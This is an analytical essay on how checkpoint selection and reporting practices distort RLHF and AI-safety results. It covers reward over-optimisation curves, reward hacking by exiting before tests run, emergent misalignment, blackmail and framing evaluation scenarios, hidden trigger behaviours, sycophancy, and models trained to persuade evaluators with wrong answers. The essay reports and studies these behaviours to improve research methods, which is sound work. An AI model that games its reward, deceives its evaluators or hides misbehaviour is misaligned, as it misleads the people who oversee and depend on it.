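The reward model in RLHF is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so researchers call its score the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is a better score that represents what people want. Both usually rise at first, but if training goes on long enough, the gold reward peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*.

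A paper that reports only the checkpoint with the highest gold reward leaves out the fall in gold reward that comes after it. Someone training a real model can't see the gold reward, so they don't know which checkpoint to keep. Noise isn't the main problem, because the reported checkpoint really is better than the last one and a fresh test would confirm its score.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the curve

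Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of reward over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because the gold model could score any answer without human labels, they could track the gold reward throughout each run.

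They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting model. For each answer the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. Its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to training time. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

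R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α. The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to the reward model failing on unfamiliar answers. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which that was true, and then reward answers that are far too long. They also considered independent normal noise as an explanation for the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus such noise, a fixed share of every proxy gain would be real, given by the earlier formula for the real part of a winning checkpoint's lead, and the gold reward would never fall.

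### Where the peak lies

At the peak the slope of R is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, so

d\* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this back makes the bracket in the formula equal to β, so the peak has height βd\*.

With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55, and its height is 0.3 × 7.4 = 2.22. The gain falls to zero at d = e³ ≈ 20.1. Lowering β to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 13.5 and raises it to 3.37, so a team that predicts the peak from a slightly wrong fit can be far off.

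If training stops at x times the peak distance, the policy keeps a share x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are:

| Stopping distance, as a multiple of d\* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain kept | 60% | 85% | 100% | 89% | 61% | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, and stopping at half the right distance falls short of the peak by much less than stopping at twice that distance.

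### What later experiments changed

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the hump with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

Extrapolating the formula has worked less well. Gao and colleagues used it to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the distance in k equal stages, the gold reward rises by an extra βd log k. The peak would then be k times as far out and k times as high. They warned that this could hold only up to some limit. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

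Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that use a large reward model as the gold standard. These experiments don't measure the additional error that arises when people prefer answers that only look good.

### One run, four ways to stop

Suppose the run with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 continues to d = 15, and the team saves 15 evenly spaced checkpoints. The proxy reward rises throughout. The team can also pay people to rate answers from the five checkpoints at d = 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. We assume that individual ratings average to the gold reward, with a standard deviation of 2.

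| How the team chooses a checkpoint | Its gold reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Highest gold reward | 2.21 |
| Highest average rating, 500 ratings in all | 2.15 |
| Highest average rating, 50 ratings in all | 2.03 |
| Highest proxy reward | 1.31 |
| Final checkpoint | 1.31 |

A paper that reports 2.21 gives a figure 68 per cent higher than a user with only the proxy would get. Testing the proxy reward on new prompts wouldn't help, because the fault is in the reward model, not the prompts. Waiting for the proxy reward to level off is no safer, because the true reward may already be falling by then, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The paper argues that a sound stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality.

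Selecting by human ratings, as in the two rows that use them, works surprisingly well because the curve is flat near its peak, so checkpoints close to the best one are nearly as good. Even 50 ratings recover most of the loss. The team would still need fresh ratings for its report, because the ratings used to select the winner would average 2.29 with 500 ratings and 2.68 with 50, both above the true score of any checkpoint in the run.

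Some stopping rules need no gold reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward functions as vectors and assume the user can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when a further step could lower the return under some reward function within that angle. This protects against the worst case, but it can stop training too early, since the return under most of the other reward functions within the angle would still be rising. The user also needs a way to choose the bound.

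### Peak or end of training?

Whether a fix for over-optimisation appears to work can depend on whether peak or final scores are compared. Suppose method A is the run above and method B has α = 0.55 and β = 0.15, so its score rises more slowly and peaks at d = 14.4.

| Scored at | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own peak | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| Distance 7 | 2.21 | 1.81 |
| Distance 15 | 1.31 | 2.16 |

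Comparing the methods at their peak scores makes them look equal and ignores that B is much harder to over-train. Comparing them at distance 15 puts B far ahead, but A's score then reflects its whole decline, some of which a sensible user would have avoided by stopping sooner. The comparison that matters in practice is how well each method does with the best stopping rule that a real user could follow.

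In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) mostly measured performance at the end of optimisation. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their seeds and combined the scores conservatively, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Every method got the same budget, usually 3,000 PPO steps. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, ensembles improved its final result by up to about 75 per cent.

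For their main PPO figure, though, they used the final gold reward to choose each method's KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, because it only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. A team that tunes the penalty on the gold reward and then reports the final checkpoint may therefore be using the gold reward to choose its stopping point, even though it never selects a checkpoint.

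The main conclusion of Coste and colleagues doesn't depend on that choice, because they also show results for every penalty they tried, and the two cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model at all of them. With an ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. There is less evidence on chance variation, because the main figure uses three PPO seeds and the other PPO plots use one.

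Sometimes researchers use the gold reward to decide when to stop training the baseline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares its method with a version of PPO that trains only up to a critical proxy score. The team chose that score by plotting earlier runs against the gold model and finding where the gold reward began to fall. The gold reward isn't available in real use, so this baseline is stronger than it would be in practice, and a win over it is more convincing.

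### A cure that repairs the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a human-written reward function that is partly wrong. In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed learn to block a motorway on-ramp, because traffic already on the motorway then moves faster. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward and collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to the reward and repeats the process. The other tasks are pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes.

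The paper plots the true reward after every round of preferences. Some rival methods eventually matched the new method, but their scores swung up and down as more preferences came in. The paper calls these methods impractical "without ground-truth evaluation", since a user couldn't tell a good round from a bad one. Reporting only each method's best round would have hidden the new method's steadier performance.

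The competing methods that limit how far the policy may move from the reference policy also benefited from the true reward, which the team used to pick the type and strength of the limit. The team tuned the learning rate and network size for all the reward-learning methods, including its own, on data that included the behaviour of a policy trained on the true reward. The paper's claim that its own method never uses such privileged information is therefore not quite right.

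The main results use three seeds. An appendix adds six more for the new method and four rivals, and reports the interquartile mean of all nine with 95 per cent intervals. In every task except traffic, the new method beat every rival significantly "in at least one iteration". This standard is lenient, because a method no better than its rival would meet it 22 per cent of the time over ten independent comparisons. The consistency of the results is more persuasive. After the new method began collecting preferences, no rival significantly beat it, and from the second round on, its interquartile mean was at least as high as every rival's in all four tasks.

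The extra seeds cover fewer rounds than the original three in every task but the grid world, so claims about final performance in the other tasks still rest on three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the interquartile mean because some results were heavy-tailed or split into two groups. But with nine runs, it drops the two worst, so a method that went badly wrong in two runs could still get an excellent score. Those two runs may be the most important ones for judging a remedy for reward hacking.

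They also tested whether a repaired reward stays safe under longer training. It did in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the policy eventually got worse. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which users can do without seeing the true reward.

### The same hump without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points.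 Under weak constraints, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rates more firmly than the exact formula. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far for the ranges tested so far when it says that aggressive optimisation "inevitably" does harm at high KL divergence.

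A team using DPO has even less information for deciding when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a good guide to the win rate. In practice, the team has to use a judge to estimate the win rate. It can buy verdicts from GPT-4, unlike a gold reward, so it can stop training at the highest win rate. But the judge is then part of the training method, so the final score should come from new prompts and preferably from a different judge.

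Researchers who show the whole trade-off don't have to choose a stopping point for the comparison. For example, in one experiment, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares variants of DPO by win rate and KL divergence across a range of penalty strengths.

### Early stopping on forbidden labels

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI met the same problem in supervised training and kept the two kinds of score apart. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model label data and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

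(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, because it was learning to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and by 15 points on a set of 22 language tasks, compared with using the final checkpoint. On the language tasks, stopping according to held-out weak labels, which a real user could do, captured only about a third of that gain.

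Burns and colleagues say that early stopping on true labels is cheating and not a valid method. Their main results on the language tasks stop on weak labels, and those on the preference task use no early stopping. They add that noise may make the best scores slightly too high. The effect on PGR could be larger, because PGR magnifies small errors. If the supervisor scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80, one point of accuracy is worth 10 points of PGR. With an evaluation noise of half a point, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints could then raise PGR by as much as 7.7 points. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the decline was clearest where the gap between the models was large.

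The score from stopping on true labels was still useful for diagnosis, even though it was not a fair result to report. Burns and colleagues tried an extra training term that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, this term cut the advantage of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping from 15 points to about 5. This suggests that the students were copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which a table of final scores would not have shown.

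Later work has confirmed the overfitting but hasn't settled how to decide when to stop training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) instead improves the labels and the questions, and reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of up to 100 per cent on some models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for a simplified network that a good stopping time exists when data are plentiful, but that time depends on properties of the data that a user may not know.

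### When the peak is the right number

A peak score measures the best that a method could reach with perfect stopping, and some questions are about exactly that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

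where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and only more data can.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. These peaks were close to linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this range, √(log M) grows by only 40 per cent as M grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well.

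Aouad and colleagues choose n by the gold reward on the same 128 prompts that they report. This would be a serious fault if they were recommending a value of n, but their theory concerns the best attainable reward, and they state that they use the observed peak. Neighbouring values of n also share most of their answers, which limits the bias from noise. Scoring every proxy at the largest n would have mixed up the effect of the amount of data with the damage from over-optimisation.

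Because the curve is flat near its peak, a few hundred human ratings may be enough to bring a team close to the peak score. If so, that score is a reasonable estimate of what a careful developer would get on tasks that people can judge. The estimate doesn't hold in the case that Burns and colleagues had in mind, in which the model is more capable than its supervisors and nobody can supply the labels that would show when to stop.

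## How do these practices distort experiments on model misbehaviour?

In the results discussed so far, the score that best supports a team's claim has almost always been the highest one. Safety researchers also measure how often a model deceives people, cheats on tests or helps with harmful requests, and whether a high or low rate helps their case depends on the claim. A team gains by reporting the best-behaved checkpoint if it wants to show that a technique makes models safer, or the worst-behaved one if it wants to show that some kind of training causes misbehaviour.

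### Good news and bad news from the same run

Suppose all ten checkpoints of a run misbehave on exactly 10 per cent of prompts, and a team tests each one on a separate sample of 100 prompts. On average, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be 5.7 per cent and the highest 14.8 per cent. Against a baseline of 10 per cent, these look like a 43 per cent reduction and a 48 per cent increase, although training did not change the true rate.

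Rare misbehaviour is even easier to hide. If the true rate is 1 per cent and a team tests ten checkpoints on 100 prompts each, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one checkpoint will show no misbehaviour. Even if the team picks a checkpoint in advance, a clean result on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

Developers need to know what a model can do at its best when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI rated the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice for such capabilities. If luck inflated the score, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, which is usually a smaller mistake than missing the capability.

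The highest score is a poor basis for comparing models because a model with more saved checkpoints will tend to look more dangerous. When a developer uses the same test to show that a safeguard has removed a capability, the lowest score, rather than the highest, supports the claim.

### Capability from one checkpoint, safety from another

Developers usually choose which checkpoint to release by looking at capability. Here are invented results for four checkpoints of one run:

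| Training step | Coding tasks solved (%) | Prompts with misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 |
| 200 | 52 | 6 |
| 300 | 61 | 18 |
| 400 | 59 | 12 |
| Average | 53 | 10 |

The team releases the checkpoint from step 300, which solves 61 per cent of the tasks and misbehaves on 18 per cent of the prompts. If its report pairs the 61 per cent with the 4 per cent misbehaviour rate from step 100, it combines results that no single checkpoint achieved. Using the average misbehaviour rate of 10 per cent, though seemingly more neutral, still understates the released model's rate by almost half.

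The size of this error depends on how closely capability and misbehaviour go together. If both are roughly normally distributed across checkpoints with correlation r, the most capable of K checkpoints will on average exceed the mean misbehaviour rate by

r × σ × c,

where σ is the standard deviation of misbehaviour across checkpoints and c is the constant for the best of K, which is 1.54 for ten. With r = 0.6 and σ = 5 points, that comes to 4.6 points. If the more capable checkpoints behave better, r is negative and the average makes the released model look worse than it is.

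*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a similar result for choosing between sampled answers. If higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, picking the highest-scoring one increases misalignment, and picking from more candidates never reduces it. The effect reverses if higher-scoring answers are less often misaligned.

Companies face related choices when they publish safety results. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to capture the vast majority of use, and capability evaluations at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. Each choice suits its purpose, but the safety scores don't measure how the model behaves at maximum effort, where it is presumably most capable.

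Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Claude Mythos 5 and inferred that Claude Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two products share the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable, but the same model can behave differently depending on how a company deploys it. When Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt (the text that precedes a user's messages) made the model safer. Behaviour also changes between versions. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, so a safety score from one version may not apply to the next.

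### Pooled answers or separate runs?

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as badly behaved.

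Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether developers could provide this protection in advance. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then used GRPO to train it on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another, and two come from scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

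The documents led the model to describe hacking favourably, as intended, but did not protect it from misalignment. After learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

The main figure shows 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from evaluation samples pooled over all runs in a condition. Jose and Stastny point out that these intervals can understate the variation between runs, so in an appendix they reduce each run to one score and repeat the comparison. The four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary runs between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible when comparing four runs with five.

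The two analyses agree here, but they could have disagreed. The four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, so the standard deviation between them must be between 0.07 and 0.10. The standard error of their average is therefore about 0.04 or 0.05, and testing each model on more prompts would hardly reduce it.

The team avoided the most obvious form of selection by scoring final checkpoints. Misalignment in the document-trained runs had also levelled off by then, so the final score wasn't a brief peak. The result held without the blackmail scenario (p = 0.016), which matters because the document-trained models already did badly on that scenario before reinforcement learning.

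The choice of measures is harder to assess. Petri has 38 scoring dimensions, and Jose and Stastny kept eight that were relevant to misalignment and distinguished between models. If they chose dimensions that varied across models in general, the permutation test is still valid. If they chose dimensions because they separated the document-trained models from the others, they selected for the difference they then tested, and the p-value is too small.

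The comparison also covers only models that learned to hack. Training on the documents made hacking faster and more reliable, so a developer who tried this remedy would be more likely to end up with a model that hacks.

### One average over five different models

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give consistent answers, for example by sampling several answers to a prompt and training the model on the one that a scoring model rates highest. Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on models they had first trained to misbehave, and compared how often the models misbehaved before and after the consistency training.

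One method, diverse decoding, generates candidate answers in several ways before choosing one. It reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but a fifth of the runs got worse. Because the effects varied so much, Africa and Mani use the share of runs that improved as their main measure.

It would be easy to read the 28.6 as training noise, but the 25 runs came from five base models with five seeds each. The paper gives the average change for three of the base models, and the overall average then determines what the other two must have averaged:

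| Base model | Change in reward hacking, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −61.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −36.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B, averaged together | about +2 |

Differences between base models therefore account for at least four fifths of the variance. The standard deviation among runs that share a base model is typically about 13 points or less. Someone can expect a large reduction when starting from Llama 3.1 8B but may see none when starting from one of the last two models.

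These differences also make the average much less certain. Treating the 25 runs as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −40 to −16 points. But most readers want to know what would happen with another base model, and the experiment has only five. If each base model counts as one observation, the interval is at least as wide as −63 to +8 points.

The paper's significance tests have the same weakness. Sycophancy, here the tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer, improved in only a quarter of 174 runs. The test treats the runs as 174 independent coin tosses and gives a p-value below one in ten billion, but runs that share a base model are not independent. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 on the version trained to follow instructions. Consistency training may well increase sycophancy in many models, but the evidence is weaker than that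 p-value suggests.

The paper also gives a second average for diverse decoding's effect on reward hacking, a reduction of 21.5 points, with 20 of 27 runs improving. The figures fit if this average includes one extra run for each of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. If so, reward hacking rose by about 56 points on average in those two runs. The paper reports elsewhere that reward hacking increased in all its runs at that size. A reader who saw only the average reduction could apply the method to a large model and make its reward hacking much worse.

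Selection can also happen before the treatment begins. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first stage of training had failed to produce misbehaviour. If a team judges that failure by a noisy score, the scores of the models it keeps are biased upwards, just like the score of a best checkpoint. Suppose every model truly misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, measurements have a noise of 3 points, and the team keeps only models that score above 10. The kept models average 12.4 per cent before treatment and 10 per cent when tested again afterwards, so an ineffective treatment appears to reduce misbehaviour by 2.4 points.

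This is unlikely to matter for reward hacking, where the paper lists all 125 planned runs. It could matter for emergent misalignment, where 110 of 125 runs appear and the average reduction was only 1.8 points. It can't explain the rise in sycophancy, because the bias works in the other direction.

A control group with the same starting models has the same bias, so comparing against it largely solves the problem. Africa and Mani included a control in which each model trained on its own single most probable answers, without choosing between candidates. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points in the control. In matched runs, diverse decoding reduced it by 28.9 points more than the control did, which is better evidence for the method than the before-and-after difference alone.

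### Checking a checkpoint choice

A model can have a hidden behaviour, such as answering in French whenever a particular code word appears. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained small add-on networks, called adapters, that make such a model describe what it has learned. They asked each model 100 questions, sampled five answers per question, and counted a hit if any of the five described the real behaviour.

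They saved each adapter every 25 steps up to step 200, giving them eight checkpoints to choose from. To avoid selecting on the test set, they used the same kind of check as Chang and colleagues. They randomly split the questions in half 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. In six of seven settings, the checkpoint that won most often was the one they had reported. In every setting, the held-out hit rate was within 0.003 of the reported one.

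Few papers check their choice this carefully, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. For any single checkpoint, the average score over many random halves equals the score on the full set, apart from small random differences. The check can therefore reveal inflation only if different splits select different checkpoints and the held-out score is taken from the checkpoint each split selects. The questions are also paraphrases of one another, so success on one half is little evidence of success on a different kind of question.

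The exception was a model trained to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, which went on to give harmful advice on other topics. Step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but Kutsyk and Zieliński reported step 25 because its self-reports described the harmful behaviour in more general terms. The two checkpoints were within one question of each other, so this choice didn't inflate the hit rate. But the paper also compares how many general self-reports each method produces, and for this model it reports nine times as many for the new method as for its main rival. Kutsyk and Zieliński chose the checkpoint partly for the quality that this comparison measures, and the cross-validation covers only the hit rate.

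The team also had to choose checkpoints of the misbehaving models. For three models whose narrow training had led to broader misbehaviour, it chose the checkpoint that showed that misbehaviour most strongly. The selected checkpoint of the fish-recipe model gave misaligned answers to 8.8 per cent of sea-related prompts and 2.9 per cent of general ones.

That is a sensible way to obtain a test subject, because testing an auditing tool requires a model with something to find. But quoting the 8.8 per cent as the usual result of such training would be misleading. The choice also makes detection easier. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested five checkpoints of a French-switching model, the hit rate was at most 0.08 while the behaviour was absent or weak, and above 0.50 once it was strong. Anyone auditing a weakly affected model should therefore expect worse results than the headline ones.

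### When only one model is released

Suppose a developer trains a model ten times with the same recipe. Nine of the models misbehave on 2 per cent of prompts and one on 40 per cent. The mean is 5.8 per cent, which matches none of the models. The median and the interquartile mean are both 2 per cent, because the bad run doesn't affect either.

The average is the rate to expect over many retrainings, but a company that releases one model gets that model's rate. If it picks a run without testing for misbehaviour, there is a 10 per cent chance that all its users get the model that misbehaves 40 per cent of the time. If it picks the most capable run and that happens to be the bad one, its users are certain to get that model.

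A few clean runs are weak evidence that misbehaviour is rare. If five out of five runs show no misbehaviour, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After ten clean runs, the limit is 26 per cent. A company can avoid relying on these odds by testing the model it is about to release, but only if its tests include the situations in which that model misbehaves.

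*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily tests can miss misbehaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. On a standard set of questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate reached 22.3 per cent for models trained on 20 per cent insecure code.

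Averaging over prompts can hide misbehaviour that appears only on certain prompts, as averaging over runs hides a bad run. If 5 per cent of the test prompts used the Python format and the others produced no misbehaviour, the overall rate would be only 1.1 per cent. A team that selected checkpoints by the standard questions alone would learn even less, since nearly all the checkpoints would score close to zero. It might conclude that a safety technique had removed the misbehaviour when the technique had only confined it to certain prompts.

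Even within a single format, averages can hide differences between questions. When Dubiński and colleagues averaged over all questions, misalignment under the Python format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check whether this was noise, they trained six models instead of three at the key mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

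### A fault that selection checks would miss

Some misleading results have causes other than choosing among scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at ICLR in 2025, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them more accurate. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. The paper presented the deception as an unintended result of standard training, which made it more worrying than deception that experimenters had deliberately produced.

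Other researchers reran the story experiment to build on it. At first they got the same pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each question had two possible answers, A and B, and their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting checkpoint already chose B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

The cause was in the code, which cut the stories to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) although the model could process 4,096. For most questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. In the programming task, a similar limit cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

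The critics then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the reward, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent. Guessing between the two options would achieve 50 per cent.

This shows that the original result doesn't hold in a more realistic version of the experiment, but it doesn't identify the cause. When the critics reintroduced the missing-text problems and kept their other changes, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered, and the critics overstate their result when they say the missing text was entirely responsible. They also tested only one of the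 paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human evaluators.

The original authors defended both choices. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model in the story-specific setting to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics replied that judges in the earlier research behind this idea had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper had mentioned neither choice.

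The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since real evaluators often know less than the model they are judging, but it is much less convincing for the policy. A policy that can't see the evidence cannot earn reward by being right, so it can learn almost nothing except persuasion. The experiment shows only that training can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts, not that standard RLHF does so.

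None of the usual checks for selection would have caught this fault, because the shortened stories were part of the set-up and affected every seed and checkpoint. Reporting the final checkpoint or adding training runs would have given the same result with smaller error bars, and the critics reproduced it on their first attempt. New test questions would have had the same problem if the same code had shortened their stories. The critics found the fault by looking at the answers, noticing that nearly all were the same letter, and then reading the code. To confirm it, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question.

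## Which reporting rules remove the bias, and what do they cost?

Reporting rules can deal with selective scores, small numbers of runs and unequal tuning, but they can't repair a faulty experiment. Each proposal fixes only part of the problem, and most take computing time that a team would rather use for new ideas.

### Decide on the checkpoint before training

The easiest rule is to write down, before the first run, how the reported checkpoint will be chosen. This stops a team from trying several selection methods and keeping the one that gives the best result. It removes selection bias only if the chosen method doesn't itself pick a maximum. A team that commits in advance to reporting the best of 20 checkpoints on the test set gets the same inflated score as a team that decides to do so afterwards.

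The team also needs to choose the measure and the length of training in advance. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a comparison of four ways to stabilise training. COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40. GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, and COMBO came fourth on that measure because its results stopped early. Verma advises choosing the measure and the budget before launching any runs, preferring a held-out measure, and reporting every measure for every method.

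Scoring only the final checkpoint adds noise when a policy still fluctuates at the end of training. A team can instead average over late checkpoints without selecting among them. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents to discover a hidden sequence of events that permanently changes how their environment behaves. They tested each run at 501 checkpoints and scored it by a moving average that gives most of its weight to the last ten or so. When they rescored every run by its final checkpoint alone, the main comparisons held.

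Picking the best checkpoint would have inflated the DQN baseline's scores in this experiment much more than the new method's. Over the last 20 checkpoints, a typical DQN run's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the new method. If these fluctuations were roughly normal, taking the best of the last 20 would have raised the DQN scores by about 10 to 39 points and the new method's by about 1.

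### Choose on one set of questions and report on another

Choosing a checkpoint or setting on a separate selection set removes the bias that comes from choosing it on the test questions. In the fine-tuning runs described earlier, that bias accounted for nearly the whole gain. A selection set doesn't correct for lucky training runs, and it leaves fewer questions for the reported score. If a team with 500 problems sets half aside for selection, the noise in its reported score can rise from 2.2 to 3.2 points.

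The team can recover much of that loss by choosing a checkpoint on the first half and scoring it on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. The team may choose a different checkpoint each time, so the average describes the selection rule rather than one particular model. That is suitable for a claim about a method, but a team that wants to release one model still needs to test that model on fresh questions.

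A separate test set also gives less protection against this bias the more often researchers reuse it. If they revise their method each time they see the test score, they are selecting on the test set, even if they chose each run's checkpoint without using test scores.

### Run the winning setting again

For hyperparameters, the usual remedy is *two-stage tuning*. The team first tries every setting with a few training seeds, then retrains with the best setting on new seeds and reports only the new runs.

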